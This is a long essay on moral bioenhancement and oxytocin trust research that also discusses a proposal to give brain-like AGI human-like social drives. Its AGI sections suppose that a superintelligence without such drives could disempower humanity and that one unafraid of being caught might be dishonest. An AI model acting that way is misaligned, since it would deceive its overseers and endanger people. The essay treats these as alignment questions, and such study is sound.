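# Moral bioenhancement and the amplification of empathy in brain-like AGI

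## Two proposals to strengthen concern for others

Moral bioenhancement is the use of drugs, hormones, brain stimulation or genetic means to improve people's moral motives or conduct. Its best-known advocates, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that humanity now has the means to wipe out life on Earth and that moral education alone will probably not keep people from using them. Thomas Douglas, another philosopher, has since 2008 defended the more modest claim that a person can sometimes choose such a treatment without doing anything wrong.

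A related proposal from AI safety concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Engineers may one day build an AGI on the same principles as the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, suggests giving such a machine modified versions of the drives that make people care about one another. Its programmers would have to decide how strong to make those drives. Like doctors using a drug to increase a patient's concern for others, they would need to know what happens to a mind when they increase that concern and change nothing else.

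### A hormone spray and what it changes

Oxytocin is a hormone that influences social behaviour. In 2005 a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported in *Nature* that an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting. Some later studies replicated the result, while others found no general effect. Many of these studies were small, and critics said that researchers had chosen their hypotheses after seeing the results. In August 2026 Fehr, Bodo Vogt, Paul Bengart and Carolyn Declerck published a larger test, which the University of Zurich described in *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*.

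The team recruited 359 men who scored low on a questionnaire about their disposition to trust, and randomly gave each one oxytocin or a placebo. The men then played a trust game. In the usual version, a player decides how much money to send to an anonymous stranger, the experimenter multiplies the sum, and the stranger decides how much to send back. The men given oxytocin sent about 15% more than those given the placebo. When the researchers added data from a comparable earlier study, for 578 men in all, the difference was almost 17%. The findings count against the idea that oxytocin makes everybody more trusting. Even within this low-trust group, the least trusting men did not respond more than the others.

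This may not count as moral bioenhancement, even though the hormone is a biological means and made people act in a more trusting way. Nobody knows why it works. Fehr guesses that it may either strengthen the expectation that other people will cooperate or reduce the fear of being cheated. Neither amounts to caring more about the stranger. Someone who sends more money because he expects more back may be no more concerned about the recipient than before.

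In *Moral neuroenhancement*, Earp, Douglas and Savulescu give a definition that deals with cases like this. A treatment can boost a function without leaving anyone better off. A stronger memory, for example, does not benefit a soldier who wants to forget the war. They therefore reserve the term "moral neuroenhancement" for changes that make someone a morally better agent, or can reasonably be expected to. Whether a dose of oxytocin qualifies then depends on who takes it, what that person values and what decisions they will soon face.

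Besides oxytocin, their survey of possible means covers drugs that alter serotonin or testosterone to curb aggression, electric or magnetic stimulation through the skull, and electrodes in the brain. The results closest to ordinary life come from medicine, where doctors have given methylphenidate or lithium to violent offenders with attention deficit disorder, and to children with conduct disorder, to make them less aggressive. Some critics call this behaviour control and deny that it improves anyone morally.

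### Empathy, sympathy, altruism and justice

Much of the writing on moral enhancement discusses raising "empathy", but the word's many meanings make it an awkward basis for policy. *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?* quotes Hodges and Klein's remark that there are "almost as many definitions of empathy as there are researchers". The philosopher Jesse Prinz reports an experiment that helps distinguish the main meanings, and Persson and Savulescu (2017) discuss it in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*. Subjects read about a woman waiting for medical treatment and overwhelmingly chose to move her up the waiting list, ahead of anonymous patients in greater need.

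Empathy is sharing or imagining another's feelings, so a reader of her story who empathises pictures what the illness and the waiting are like for her. Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who wrote *Against Empathy*, take empathy to be actually feeling what one believes the other person feels. But Persson and Savulescu think that we can only imagine another's feelings, because if a friend hits a thumb with a hammer, nobody else's thumb hurts. All four agree that knowing about the pain is not enough to make anyone help, since a con man or a torturer may know perfectly well how his victim feels.

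Sympathy is being moved by another's welfare, whether or not one shares the feeling. The reader is sorry that the woman is ill, and may be sorry without picturing anything. Altruism is wanting things to go well for her, for her own sake. It doesn't require anything to be sorry about, since one can wish a healthy and cheerful person well.

The sense of justice is the desire to do what one thinks is just or fair. In the waiting-list case, the patients ahead of the woman need the treatment more, so a reader with a strong sense of justice would leave the list alone, however sad her story. A reader with strong empathy but little sense of justice would move her up, and a drug that further increased this reader's empathy would make that unfair choice more likely, even if the drug worked as intended.

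Persson and Savulescu name altruism and the sense of justice as the two "core moral dispositions" and deny that people become better the more they empathise. *Could Moral Enhancement Interventions be Medically Indicated?* is therefore a little unfair in crediting them with the view that moral enhancement consists in raising empathy. They do think that empathy gives concern for others its force, and that reason has to direct it.

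Strengthening the sense of justice also has risks. *On the uneasy alliance between moral bioenhancement and utilitarianism* points out that, under Persson and Savulescu's definition, enhancing someone's sense of justice means enhancing the desire to do what that person *regards* as just. Someone with a bad theory of fairness would presumably act on it with more energy. Anger is also part of the sense of justice, which Persson and Savulescu trace to the habit of responding in kind, with gratitude towards those who help and an urge to punish those who harm.

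### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes's proposal rests on a theory that divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, starts out untrained. A newborn's cortex produces little of use, and it builds a model of the world, plans and habits only through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution fixed most of its workings in advance, and its signals train the learning subsystem. According to an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, the learning parts of squirrel and human brains have largely the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

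Three terms matter for everything that follows, and Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, keeps them carefully apart.

Reward is a signal inside the brain. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal that eating sets off, not the cheese itself. The reward function is the part of a learning system that scores what happens as good or bad, which shapes what the system comes to want.

An innate drive is a built-in circuit that produces reward or punishment (negative reward). Hunger and aversion to pain are rough everyday names for such circuits.

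A desire, by contrast, is learned. When a concept is active in the mind just before a reward arrives, the learner comes to find that concept attractive as an end in itself. Byrnes's examples are world peace and a nap. No circuit in the hypothalamus represents world peace, and a person comes to desire it through years of learning, which builds on drives that respond to much cruder things. The learner drops a desire when it stops predicting reward, so it seems that lessons in kindness would not last long in a brain-like AGI if nothing in its reward function supported them.

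A chess program can become very good at winning or at losing, depending on which one is rewarded. Programmers could likewise put any reward function they want into the source code of a brain-like AGI, as Byrnes (2026) notes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. If they put in nothing social, he expects a capable machine that is callously indifferent to human welfare. He therefore looks to human drives for a starting point, above all to what he calls Sympathy Reward (from believing that a friend feels good) and Approval Reward (from believing that a friend or idol thinks well of oneself). He does not want to copy human drives exactly, because human social instincts also produce bloodlust and teenage angst.

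No such AGI exists, and Byrnes calls it hypothetical. Today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, work differently. Developers first train them to predict text and later use reward signals, but build in nothing like a hypothalamus that keeps training the system throughout its life. What a language model has learned stays fixed once training ends. Byrnes doubts that language models will become true general intelligence. Many AI researchers think they might, and the *Asterisk* essay, which is friendly to Byrnes, concedes that if they do, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

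The essay also describes the details of the theory as far from validated, though the broad picture has some support. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem of mice contain a disproportionately large share of the brain's cell types. This is roughly what one would expect if detailed evolved instructions were stored there and the cortex did the learning, but it falls far short of showing that a particular circuit makes people kind.

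### Where the comparison holds and where it may not

What the two proposals share is this: someone raises the strength of a social motive in a mind that has many other motives. For an AGI, "strength" has a fairly exact meaning. In a simplified form, the total reward at any moment is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is the reward that one drive issues and each w is that drive's strength, a multiplier. Amplifying a drive means raising its w and leaving the others alone. If a system simply maximised R, only the ratios would matter. Doubling every w would change nothing about its choices. Doubling the w on sympathy alone would have the same effect as halving the w on every other drive. Learning in a brain is messier than this, but the arithmetic shows why nobody can add concern for others to a mind and leave the balance of its motives untouched.

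Byrnes reasons that because an arbitrarily weak Sympathy Reward would do nothing and an arbitrarily strong one would override every other motive, a usable range must lie somewhere between, though he admits that he does not know where. People already vary along something like this scale. In *Social drives 1*, he treats the strength of Sympathy Reward as a character trait, with some people unable to think of anything but ending a friend's suffering and others not too bothered by it.

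The comparison is looser for a drug, because nobody has shown that oxytocin acts on anything like a multiplier. If it works by making men expect cooperation, then in Byrnes's terms it changes a belief in the learning subsystem and may leave the drives unchanged. Persson and Savulescu face a similar difficulty when they ask whether a drug that enhanced empathy would make people empathise more readily or make each act of empathy move them more. They conclude that the two are hard to separate. In an AGI they might be fairly easy to separate, because Byrnes's sketch has one ingredient that gets the machine to think about people's feelings and another that attaches reward to those thoughts.

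The starting points also differ. A human patient already has the drives, along with friends, habits and a long memory of what happens to people who behave badly, so a drug slightly adjusts an arrangement that mostly works. The AGI's designer writes the drives from scratch. This lets the designer leave out spite, but it is also dangerous because there is no working arrangement to fall back on. Human drives operate in someone who grows up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. Byrnes warns against assuming that the same drives would produce the same behaviour in a machine that has none of these.

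In other ways the designer is far better placed than any doctor. A designer can copy the system, run the copies at different strengths, record every reward signal and return to a saved version if a setting turns out badly. Fehr and his colleagues, by contrast, needed 359 men to compare one hormone with a placebo. The designer's records would show exactly what the system was rewarded for, but the designer would still have to work out what it had come to want, because the system learns its desires and nobody writes them down.

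Persson, Savulescu, Douglas and the critics quoted above were writing about human beings. Applying their arguments to an AGI is an inference, and its strength depends on how closely the AGI resembles humans on the point in question. Some authors have worked on related questions. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021), in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy*, hold that all machines are psychopaths by default and propose to build algorithms from observations of how people empathise. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* instead considers AI as a tool for the moral enhancement of humans.

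Persson and Savulescu defend empathy against Bloom and Prinz partly on the ground that people who lost it might stop caring about anyone. On their account, imagined pain moves us because it resembles pain we have felt, which is why people born unable to feel pain cannot empathise with those who do. An AGI may never have felt pain either, but it could still care about a patient in pain, because its designer could attach reward directly to the belief that the patient feels better. This would give the AGI a kind of sympathy without empathy. Nobody has yet been able to test whether such sympathy would be as dependable as the human kind.

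## The argument that humans need moral enhancement

Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, set out to refute what he calls the Bioconservative Thesis, which holds that even if biomedical enhancement were possible and legal, it would be wrong for anyone to use it, now or in the next hundred years or so. A single permissible case would be enough to refute it. Douglas looked for one in moral enhancement because the usual objections are weakest there. Most of them concern harm to other people. For example, a woman who makes herself more intelligent may beat her neighbours to a job. If she gave herself better motives instead, her neighbours would probably benefit.

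His definition concerns only motives and does not require better behaviour. A person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one could reasonably expect to give her "morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had". The words "taken in sum" allow for a treatment that makes one motive worse, provided the whole set improves.

It is harder to say which changes would count as moral enhancement. Some philosophers think the best motive is a belief reached by correct reasoning, and others put sympathy first. More sympathy might improve a cold person but do nothing for someone already overwhelmed by it. The best motive may also depend on a person's role, since love may suit a parent but not a judge. Douglas avoids these problems by proposing to weaken bad emotions instead of adding good ones. His two examples of "counter-moral" emotions are a strong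 aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Racial aversion is a bad motive in itself. It also biases a person who is trying to reason fairly and blocks sympathy for members of the group, so both schools have reason to want it removed. Aggression can be useful, as when a bystander has to stop an attack in the street, and Douglas claims only that weakening some emotions would sometimes be an improvement.

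He then imagines a man named Smith, who can take a pill that weakens such an emotion. Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons, the pill has no side effects, and without it he would have some bad motives. Douglas finds no good reason for Smith to refuse. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that enhancement shows too little acceptance of what is "given" to us, but surely a man should not accept his own bad motives. Others call such a pill unnatural. If they mean that it is artificial, so is treating disease, which few people think wrong.

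I think most readers would agree that the argument works, but it works partly because Douglas has stipulated away nearly everything that would worry a doctor. It shows only that it is permissible for Smith to take a pill, not that anyone needs one.

### From permission to urgency

Persson and Savulescu argue for the need. They published their argument in the same year as Douglas and developed it in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Its main steps are these:

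1. It is easier to do great harm than to do equally great good.
2. Technology keeps increasing the harm that one person or a small group can do.
3. Evolution gave humans a concern for others that is short in range.
4. Moral education is too slow to make up the difference.
5. Therefore people should look for biomedical means of moral enhancement as well.

In support of the first step, Persson and Savulescu point out that most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving a car into a crowd. Hardly any of them will ever have the chance to save as many, because those people would have to be in danger and the reader would have to be in the right place to help. The bioethicist John Harris, their most persistent critic, replies that a vaccine can save as many people as the disease would have killed. Persson and Savulescu answer that the campaign against smallpox took ten years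 and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released the virus in the major airports could start an epidemic much faster and with less medical knowledge.

They add a second argument, which looks weaker. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if any one card is removed but needs all or most of its cards to stay up. So a killer is responsible for the loss of the victim's whole future, they say, while a rescuer supplies only one of countless conditions for that future and deserves less credit. But they define benefiting people as making them better off than they would have been without the act. If a lifeguard saves a woman who then lives forty good years, the lifeguard has benefited her by exactly what a murderer would have taken from her. The first step doesn't depend on this argument, because opportunities to kill are far more common than opportunities to save. The asymmetry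 is plain at the extreme, where a nuclear power might end all worthwhile life on Earth for ever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

The second step is hard to dispute. In the middle of the last century a few states acquired the power to destroy the world, and Persson and Savulescu expect that perhaps millions of people will acquire it this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. Among that many people, some will want to use it. But such large numbers also make the proposed remedy look worse. If ten million people could make a deadly virus and one in a hundred thousand of them wanted to release it, there would be a hundred such people. A treatment that reformed nine in ten of them would leave ten, and one may be enough to destroy the world.

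These people would also be the least likely to volunteer. Persson and Savulescu recognized this in 2008 and wanted safe moral enhancement to be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, according to the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014). Ordinary people may be reluctant too. In a survey cited in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, empathy and kindness were the traits respondents were least willing to enhance, out of nineteen that biomedicine might enhance.

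The third step concerns voters more than terrorists. *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of the book (Persson and Savulescu, 2012), argues that for most of our history people lived in groups small enough for everyone to know everyone, with tools that affected only their surroundings. Human concern suited those conditions. People still care little about strangers, especially large numbers of them, and they prefer the present to the future. They also feel hardly any responsibility for what they fail to do, or for their small share in what millions do together. This helps to explain why rich democracies have done so little about climate change. The problem calls for a different treatment from the threat posed by a malicious few. A drug that made most voters somewhat more concerned about future generations might change climate policy without stopping any terrorists.

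On education, they observe that moral behaviour has improved far less than technology in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers. Knowledge accumulates, and one generation can build its mathematics into calculators for the next. But moral competence mostly dies with the person who acquired it, so each generation has to start the training again. Knowing what is right is also not enough to make people do it, just as many smokers know they should stop but keep smoking.

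The psychologist Steven Pinker is more hopeful about reason. He suggests that the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, about three points per decade, may help explain why violence declined in the century's second half. Persson and Savulescu accept that reason matters a great deal, but they doubt that it can widen our concern for others on its own. Reason and self-interest might lead a traveller to rob and kill an injured stranger in the wilderness. Without any sympathy, we might be indifferent to the suffering of millions.

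This is a good reply to Pinker, but it doesn't show that education is too slow. Morality could lag far behind technology and still improve fast enough, and Persson and Savulescu don't estimate how much improvement would be enough. They also admit that moral bioenhancement worthy of the name is practically impossible now and may arrive too late to help, so education might still improve morality sooner.

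The argument still supports research into moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu also claim that until moral enhancement exists, scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and so are drugs that speed it up by making people cleverer. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that holding back cognitive enhancement would also hold back the search for moral enhancement. Persson and Savulescu had already granted in 2011 that a halt would make no sense, since cleverer scientists might be needed to find drugs for moral enhancement in time.

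### Progress without drugs

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell argue that the evolutionary origins of human morality do not show that we need drugs to improve it. They have no general objection to enhancement and agree that the dangers are real. But a trait shaped by natural selection need not be rigid. Water fleas, for example, evolved to grow armour only where there are predators. Human morality, they argue, is far more flexible. People restrict their concern to their own group when they detect signs of infectious disease or scarcity, or when their culture teaches them that outsiders are dangerous, and their concern can widen when these conditions are absent.

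Some historical evidence supports this. Societies abolished slavery and built a system of international human rights without biomedical enhancement. Buchanan and Powell connect such changes with conditions that governments can influence: states that suppress private violence, courts that settle disputes, and markets in which strangers profit from dealing with each other. They also note that developed democracies almost never fight one another, though scholars disagree about why.

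Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, reply that they never took moral attitudes to be hard-wired. They consider these attitudes more open to cultural influence than Buchanan and Powell do. In *Moral Hard-Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, they had already denied that biomedical enhancement would be a "magic bullet" and proposed using it alongside cultural and social measures. Buchanan and Powell find it "difficult to fault" the modest claim that every possible remedy deserves investigation. But they reject the idea that drugs will be crucial, because a treatment would have to reach most of the world quickly, with large risks and probably some coercion.

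So the disagreement is largely about priorities, and the example of abolition is less decisive than it looks. In *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress*, Fabiano (2020) points out that abolition took a long time and met extreme resistance, including war. He suggests that if abolitionists had had a technology that made defenders of slavery see slaves as their equals, the American Civil War might not have happened. That may be true, but slaveholders would have had to take the enhancement, and they had strong financial reasons to refuse.

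A stronger reason for doubt comes from an earlier chapter of the same book, where Buchanan and Powell call inclusive morality a "luxury good" because it is likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favourable conditions and can erode if harsh ones return. A serious water shortage or a new plague would therefore narrow people's concern for others just when they most needed to cooperate. Culture can make morality more inclusive in good times, but Persson and Savulescu are worried about crises like these. Nobody knows whether a drug would sustain inclusive morality any better in a famine.

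### Why better motives may not be enough

Climate change is also a collective problem, in which the result depends on what many parties do and each may gain by leaving the effort to others. Douglas gives an example that shows how little one person's good motives may achieve. Two people fish the same bay and agree to limit their catch. Neither can see what the other catches, but each knows the other's motives. One always keeps the agreement if her motives are good and always breaks it if they are bad. The other is self-interested and does whatever has the highest payoff. The table gives the payoffs for two people who could be this second fisher, Jim and Sam, who value future fish stocks slightly differently.

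| Self-interested fisher's choice | Partner keeps to the quota | Partner overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Jim keeps to the quota | 10 | 5 |
| Jim overfishes | 11 | 1 |
| Sam keeps to the quota | 10 | 1 |
| Sam overfishes | 9 | 5 |

If Jim's partner is good, Jim overfishes, because he gets 11 instead of 10. If she is bad, he keeps to the quota, because he gets 5 instead of 1. Her moral improvement therefore makes his conduct worse. Sam does the opposite, keeping to the quota only with a good partner. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player cheats whatever the partner is like. Douglas concludes that enhancing one person would probably not increase free-riding overall, which seems fair, but the example gives just as little reason to expect a reduction.

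Enhancing everyone might change this, since Jim would no longer gain by cheating his partner if he cared about her. But even well-meaning countries need to know what the others are doing and who should cut emissions by how much. Buchanan and Powell argue that only agreements and institutions can settle these questions in time, and that institutions often come first, with less selfish attitudes developing once institutions reward cooperation. They add that much American opposition to climate policy comes from false beliefs about the science, and that people who hold these beliefs may care a good deal about their grandchildren. People cannot learn which experts to trust by taking a drug. Persson and Savulescu can fairly answer that someone has to want the institutions before anyone can build them, and that voters who cared more about strangers would be more willing to pay for them.

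### What would count as success

These authors could agree about the dangers and still disagree about whether a treatment had worked. Douglas asks for better motives, while Harris wants better judgement and holds that a drug that changes feelings without changing moral reasoning is not a moral enhancement. Many people outside philosophy would presumably be satisfied with better conduct.

Better motives, conduct and judgement often go together, but not in a case from Harris and Sarah Chan that Specker and colleagues discuss. Some drugs that act on serotonin seem to make people more averse to harming others directly. In the case, a plane passenger has taken one for his violent temper when a hijacker stands up. The passenger sees that someone must overpower the man, but he cannot bring himself to hurt anybody. By Douglas's definition, the drug may still have been an enhancement, because one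 could reasonably expect the passenger to have better motives over the years as a whole. Measured by conduct, it failed during the hijacking, when it mattered most. By Harris's standard, it was never an enhancement, because the passenger's judgement was correct and the drug did not affect it. Guy Kahane and Savulescu reply that the case calls for more finely tuned treatments, which respond to the situation. That is reasonable, but a treatment that could distinguish a hijacker from a rude neighbour would have to do much of the judging itself.

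Specker and colleagues collected 85 publications on moral bioenhancement since 2008 and sorted their arguments into six groups: the need for it, agreement on what it should involve, feasibility, the means, the individual's freedom and identity, and the effects on society. Nearly every argument appeared on both sides. In their table, the question of whether a change in behaviour is enough has the most articles, with 33, followed by the question of whether moral psychology is too complex to manipulate, with 32. The claim that moral enhancement is the only hope of averting disaster has 25. So writers in this debate have argued less about whether the world is in danger than about what moral improvement is and whether biology can deliver it.

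Specker and colleagues think that many authors greatly overestimate what is feasible and pay remarkably little attention to side effects. Deep brain stimulation, which some authors propose as a moral enhancement, is already used to treat Parkinson's disease, where 50 to 71% of cases lead to family trouble, such as marital problems. Specker and colleagues would rather discuss treatments for people with specific disorders than plans to improve humanity. Their criticism most weakens Persson and Savulescu's argument, which needs a treatment that works on hundreds of millions of people, whereas Douglas's argument needs one that works on a single person, Smith.

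### Which premises hold for an AGI

The first two steps of Persson and Savulescu's argument apply to an AGI with little change, because they concern how easily complicated things break and how powerful technology has become. When they listed artificial intelligence among the dangers, they were thinking of people who might misuse it, whereas Byrnes is thinking of a machine with its own aims. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that one group has built a brain-like AGI and could easily make it far more powerful, that other groups will follow within a year or two, and that a superintelligent version could disempower humanity if it wanted to. The gap between its power and its concern for others would be much wider than in any human being.

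The third step fails because a brain-like AGI without social drives, which Byrnes calls a "ruthless sociopath AI", would have no concern for others to build on. Human concern doesn't extend far enough, but people love their children and usually help their friends, and moral reformers can start from there. Persson and Savulescu's answer to Pinker, that sympathy can spread from one group to another only if some already exists, applies fully to such an AGI. Buchanan and Powell's hopeful view of culture likewise depends on creatures that already cooperate with somebody. Strictly speaking, giving the machine its first concern for others would not be an enhancement. The word would fit only later, when someone strengthens a drive that is already there.

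Douglas's method of weakening bad emotions closely resembles part of Byrnes's plan. Besides the two drives he wants to adapt, Byrnes describes two that he would leave out: Schadenfreude Reward, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, and Provocation Reward, which makes them want to pick fights. When Smith's pill removes his hostility, the sympathy he already has can influence what he does, but a machine built without spite would still be indifferent unless its programmers also gave it sympathy.

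Slow moral education is a problem for humans but not for a brain-like AGI, because its owners could preserve its moral competence by copying the trained system, and Byrnes assumes that even training one from scratch would be quick. Biomedical enhancement is at most a supplement to upbringing and law for humans. But what a brain-like AGI learns from its lessons depends on its reward function, and Byrnes considers choosing that function by far the most important way for programmers to intervene.

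Byrnes has a short argument for modeling AGI motives on human ones. If humans can do things that ultimately lead to a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs can probably do so too. If humans can't, we are doomed whatever we build. The argument still holds if humans are not good enough to secure the future themselves but could build a machine that is. Building that machine would be one of the things humans do that lead to a good future, and a sufficiently human-like AGI could build it as well. The argument is hard to refute because it is only about what is possible, and Byrnes thinks that his scenario would probably end in human extinction.

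The claim depends on what "sufficiently" means. Humans include Pol Pot as well as the kindest nurse, so an AGI might be human-like and still be disastrous. It is also unclear which human features matter besides the drives.

Power is the hardest feature to match. Persson and Savulescu believe that ordinary human motives become dangerous in people who can destroy the world, and Byrnes's AGI would have more power than any of those people. Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on whether kindness would survive such an imbalance, and he presents the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that people are honest partly because they can imagine getting caught, which a superintelligence hardly could. The optimist replies that people also take pride in their own virtues when nobody is watching, and mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power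 in Singapore for thirty years and "stayed pretty sane and humble". The optimist adds that if human decency does need an occasional risk of exposure, programmers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it, but the pessimist doubts that they could.

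## Whether drugs and genes make people more prosocial

The 2026 oxytocin experiment followed two decades of research on whether the hormone makes people more trusting. Researchers have also tested drugs that act on serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, and searched for genes that make some people more trusting or generous than others.

### The trust game

Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, used a version of the trust game that later teams copied. An investor and a trustee, anonymous to each other, each start with 12 units of money. The investor can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 units. The experimenter triples whatever he sends, and the trustee then chooses how much to return.

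| Investor sends | Investor has left | Trustee then holds | Each has if the trustee splits the total equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 36 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 48 | 24 |

An investor who sends everything doubles his money if the trustee is fair and loses it all if the trustee is selfish. In the 2005 experiment, trustees returned slightly more on average than investors had sent, so investors gained little by trusting them. Investors who sent 12 units earned slightly less than those who sent 4 or 8.

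The amount an investor sends is the usual measure of trust, but several motives affect it. Fehr suggested two, higher expectations and less fear of being cheated. An investor may also enjoy gambling, or want the two players to have more money in total. Only the last of these motives comes close to concern for the other player.

### The first result and the first doubts

Kosfeld and colleagues gave male students in Zurich one dose of oxytocin or a placebo, and the students played a trust game 50 minutes later. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew who had taken which. The 29 investors on oxytocin sent 9.6 units on average and the 29 on placebo sent 8.1, which the team reports as a 17% difference. Thirteen of the oxytocin group sent the maximum every time, compared with six of the placebo group.

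To find out why, the team gave another 61 students the same choices and odds, but a random mechanism decided what they got back. Both groups sent 7.5 units on average, so the hormone had not simply made people more willing to gamble. The team also asked investors how much they expected the trustee to return, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. Kosfeld and colleagues therefore favoured the explanation that oxytocin weakens the aversion to being betrayed. Their result also counts somewhat against Fehr's 2026 suggestion that the hormone may strengthen the expectation of cooperation.

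The trustees are more interesting than the investors for moral bioenhancement, because a trustee can treat another person fairly or cheat him. Trustees on oxytocin did not return significantly more than trustees on placebo, whatever amount the investor had sent. The paper's title accurately refers only to an increase in trust, not in trustworthiness.

The statistical evidence was thin. The team reported a probability of 0.029 that chance alone would produce such a large increase. They used a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that oxytocin might reduce trust. A two-sided test would double the figure to 0.058, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

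Eight years later, McCullough (2013), in *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*, found only five further experiments that had tested the spray's effect on trust in this game. Nave, Camerer and McCullough (2015), in *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?*, reviewed the evidence more fully and concluded that the original finding had not replicated well. They combined seven studies and measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. The d was about 0.51 in the 2005 experiment but 0.077 across the seven studies, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.124 to 0.278. The combined data were compatible with no effect or a modest one, but hardly with one as large as the 2005 result.

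In the same year, a team in Belgium failed to replicate its own result. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) measured trust with an envelope instead of the trust game. Men answered questions about their sex lives, put the answers in an envelope and chose whether to leave it open, seal it, or seal and tape it. In an earlier experiment with 60 men, those on oxytocin had left their envelopes far more open, a very large effect (d = 2.29). If that estimate had been right, 14 participants would have been enough to find the effect again. The team tried with 95 men, using questions about the experimenter's competence, and then with 61 men and the original questions. They found no difference either time.

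The researchers suspect, among other things, that the experimenter in the first study unintentionally influenced the men because he knew who had taken oxytocin. They could not rule out a small effect, which would have taken 1,442 participants to detect. Their second replication also tested compassion, which is closer to sympathy than trust is, and oxytocin did not change compassion either.

It was also unclear how much of the hormone reached the brain. Lane and colleagues knew of one study, in 11 people, that had measured when oxytocin rises in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord after a spray. It rose after 75 minutes, but most experiments test behaviour after about 45.

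### Larger experiments

Small samples can miss real effects and exaggerate chance ones, so the field needed bigger experiments with hypotheses fixed in advance. *Oxytocin and Trust*, by Declerck, Boone and colleagues, describes one that they published in 2020. They registered their main hypothesis with a journal, then tested 677 men in Magdeburg and Antwerp. Some men sat in private cubicles and never met. Others spent time around a table in groups of eight before playing with someone from their group. The team expected oxytocin to increase trust more after this brief contact, because the hormone would make friendly signals more noticeable.

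The men who had met showed no such effect. Questionnaires suggested that sitting together had, if anything, made them feel less connected. Among the men who had not met, oxytocin seemed to increase trust, but only in those who had scored low on a questionnaire about trust two weeks earlier. Declerck and colleagues had not predicted this and advised caution, since a team that looks at enough subgroups will usually find one in which a drug appears to work.

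A group based in Maastricht then made its own attempt. In *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior*, Kroll and colleagues (2023) set out their methods before the experiment began, including a test of whether people's usual level of trust made a difference. With 211 participants, they found no evidence that oxytocin increased trust, or that its effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. That sample was too small to establish that any effect was negligible. They then added 321 participants from the 2020 experiment, just under half of its total and so probably the men who had met their partners. With all 532 people, an equivalence test showed that the plausible range of the effect lay entirely within limits the researchers had declared too small to matter.

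In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, published in August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues ran a new experiment to test the unexpected subgroup result from 2020. They recruited 359 men with low trust scores, and those on oxytocin sent about 15% more money. Each player had 12 euros, according to the University of Zurich, and everyone played anonymously. When the team added an earlier sample of 219 low-trusting men, the difference rose to 16.9%. Simple weighting implies that the difference in the earlier sample alone was about 20%. If the hypothesis came from that sample, as seems likely, the 15% from the new men is the better estimate, because a result that catches researchers' attention tends to be larger than the true effect.

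| Experiment | Participants | Had players met their partners? | Effect of oxytocin on transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues | 58 investors | No, though they had sat with other players | 17% more |
| Declerck and colleagues | 677 men | Some had | None in men who had met; more in low-trusting men who had not |
| Kroll and colleagues | 211 people | Yes | None found |
| Vogt and colleagues | 359 low-trusting men | No | About 15% more |

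### How the null result and the selective result can both be true

Suppose that half of all men are distrustful and normally send 6 units, while the other half send 10. Suppose also that oxytocin affects only the distrustful men, who then send 15% more, or 6.9 units. The overall average rises from 8 units to 8.45, which is less than 6%. With the spread of about 3 units that Kosfeld and colleagues observed, d would be 0.15. Kroll and colleagues calculated that they would need around 850 people for a good chance of detecting even a d of 0.2, by the strict standard they used for their main tests. An experiment on a few hundred unselected people could easily miss a real effect in half of them.

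The setting may also matter, since the low-trusting men who responded to oxytocin never met their partners, while Kroll's participants did. Kroll and colleagues looked for a difference between more and less trusting people, but they said in advance that they had enough participants to detect only a large one.

The game itself may be part of the explanation. An investor who already sends all 12 units cannot send more, however much a drug increases his trust. Six of Kosfeld's 29 investors on placebo sent all 12. A drug that made everyone more trusting would therefore appear to work best on the distrustful, because they can increase their transfers the most.

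The 2026 experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it included no trusting men for comparison. The claim that oxytocin works only on the distrustful depends on earlier null results. If the effect faded gradually as trust increased, one would expect the least trusting of the 359 men to respond more than the others. They did not, though the range of trust scores within this low-trusting group may have been too narrow to show a difference.

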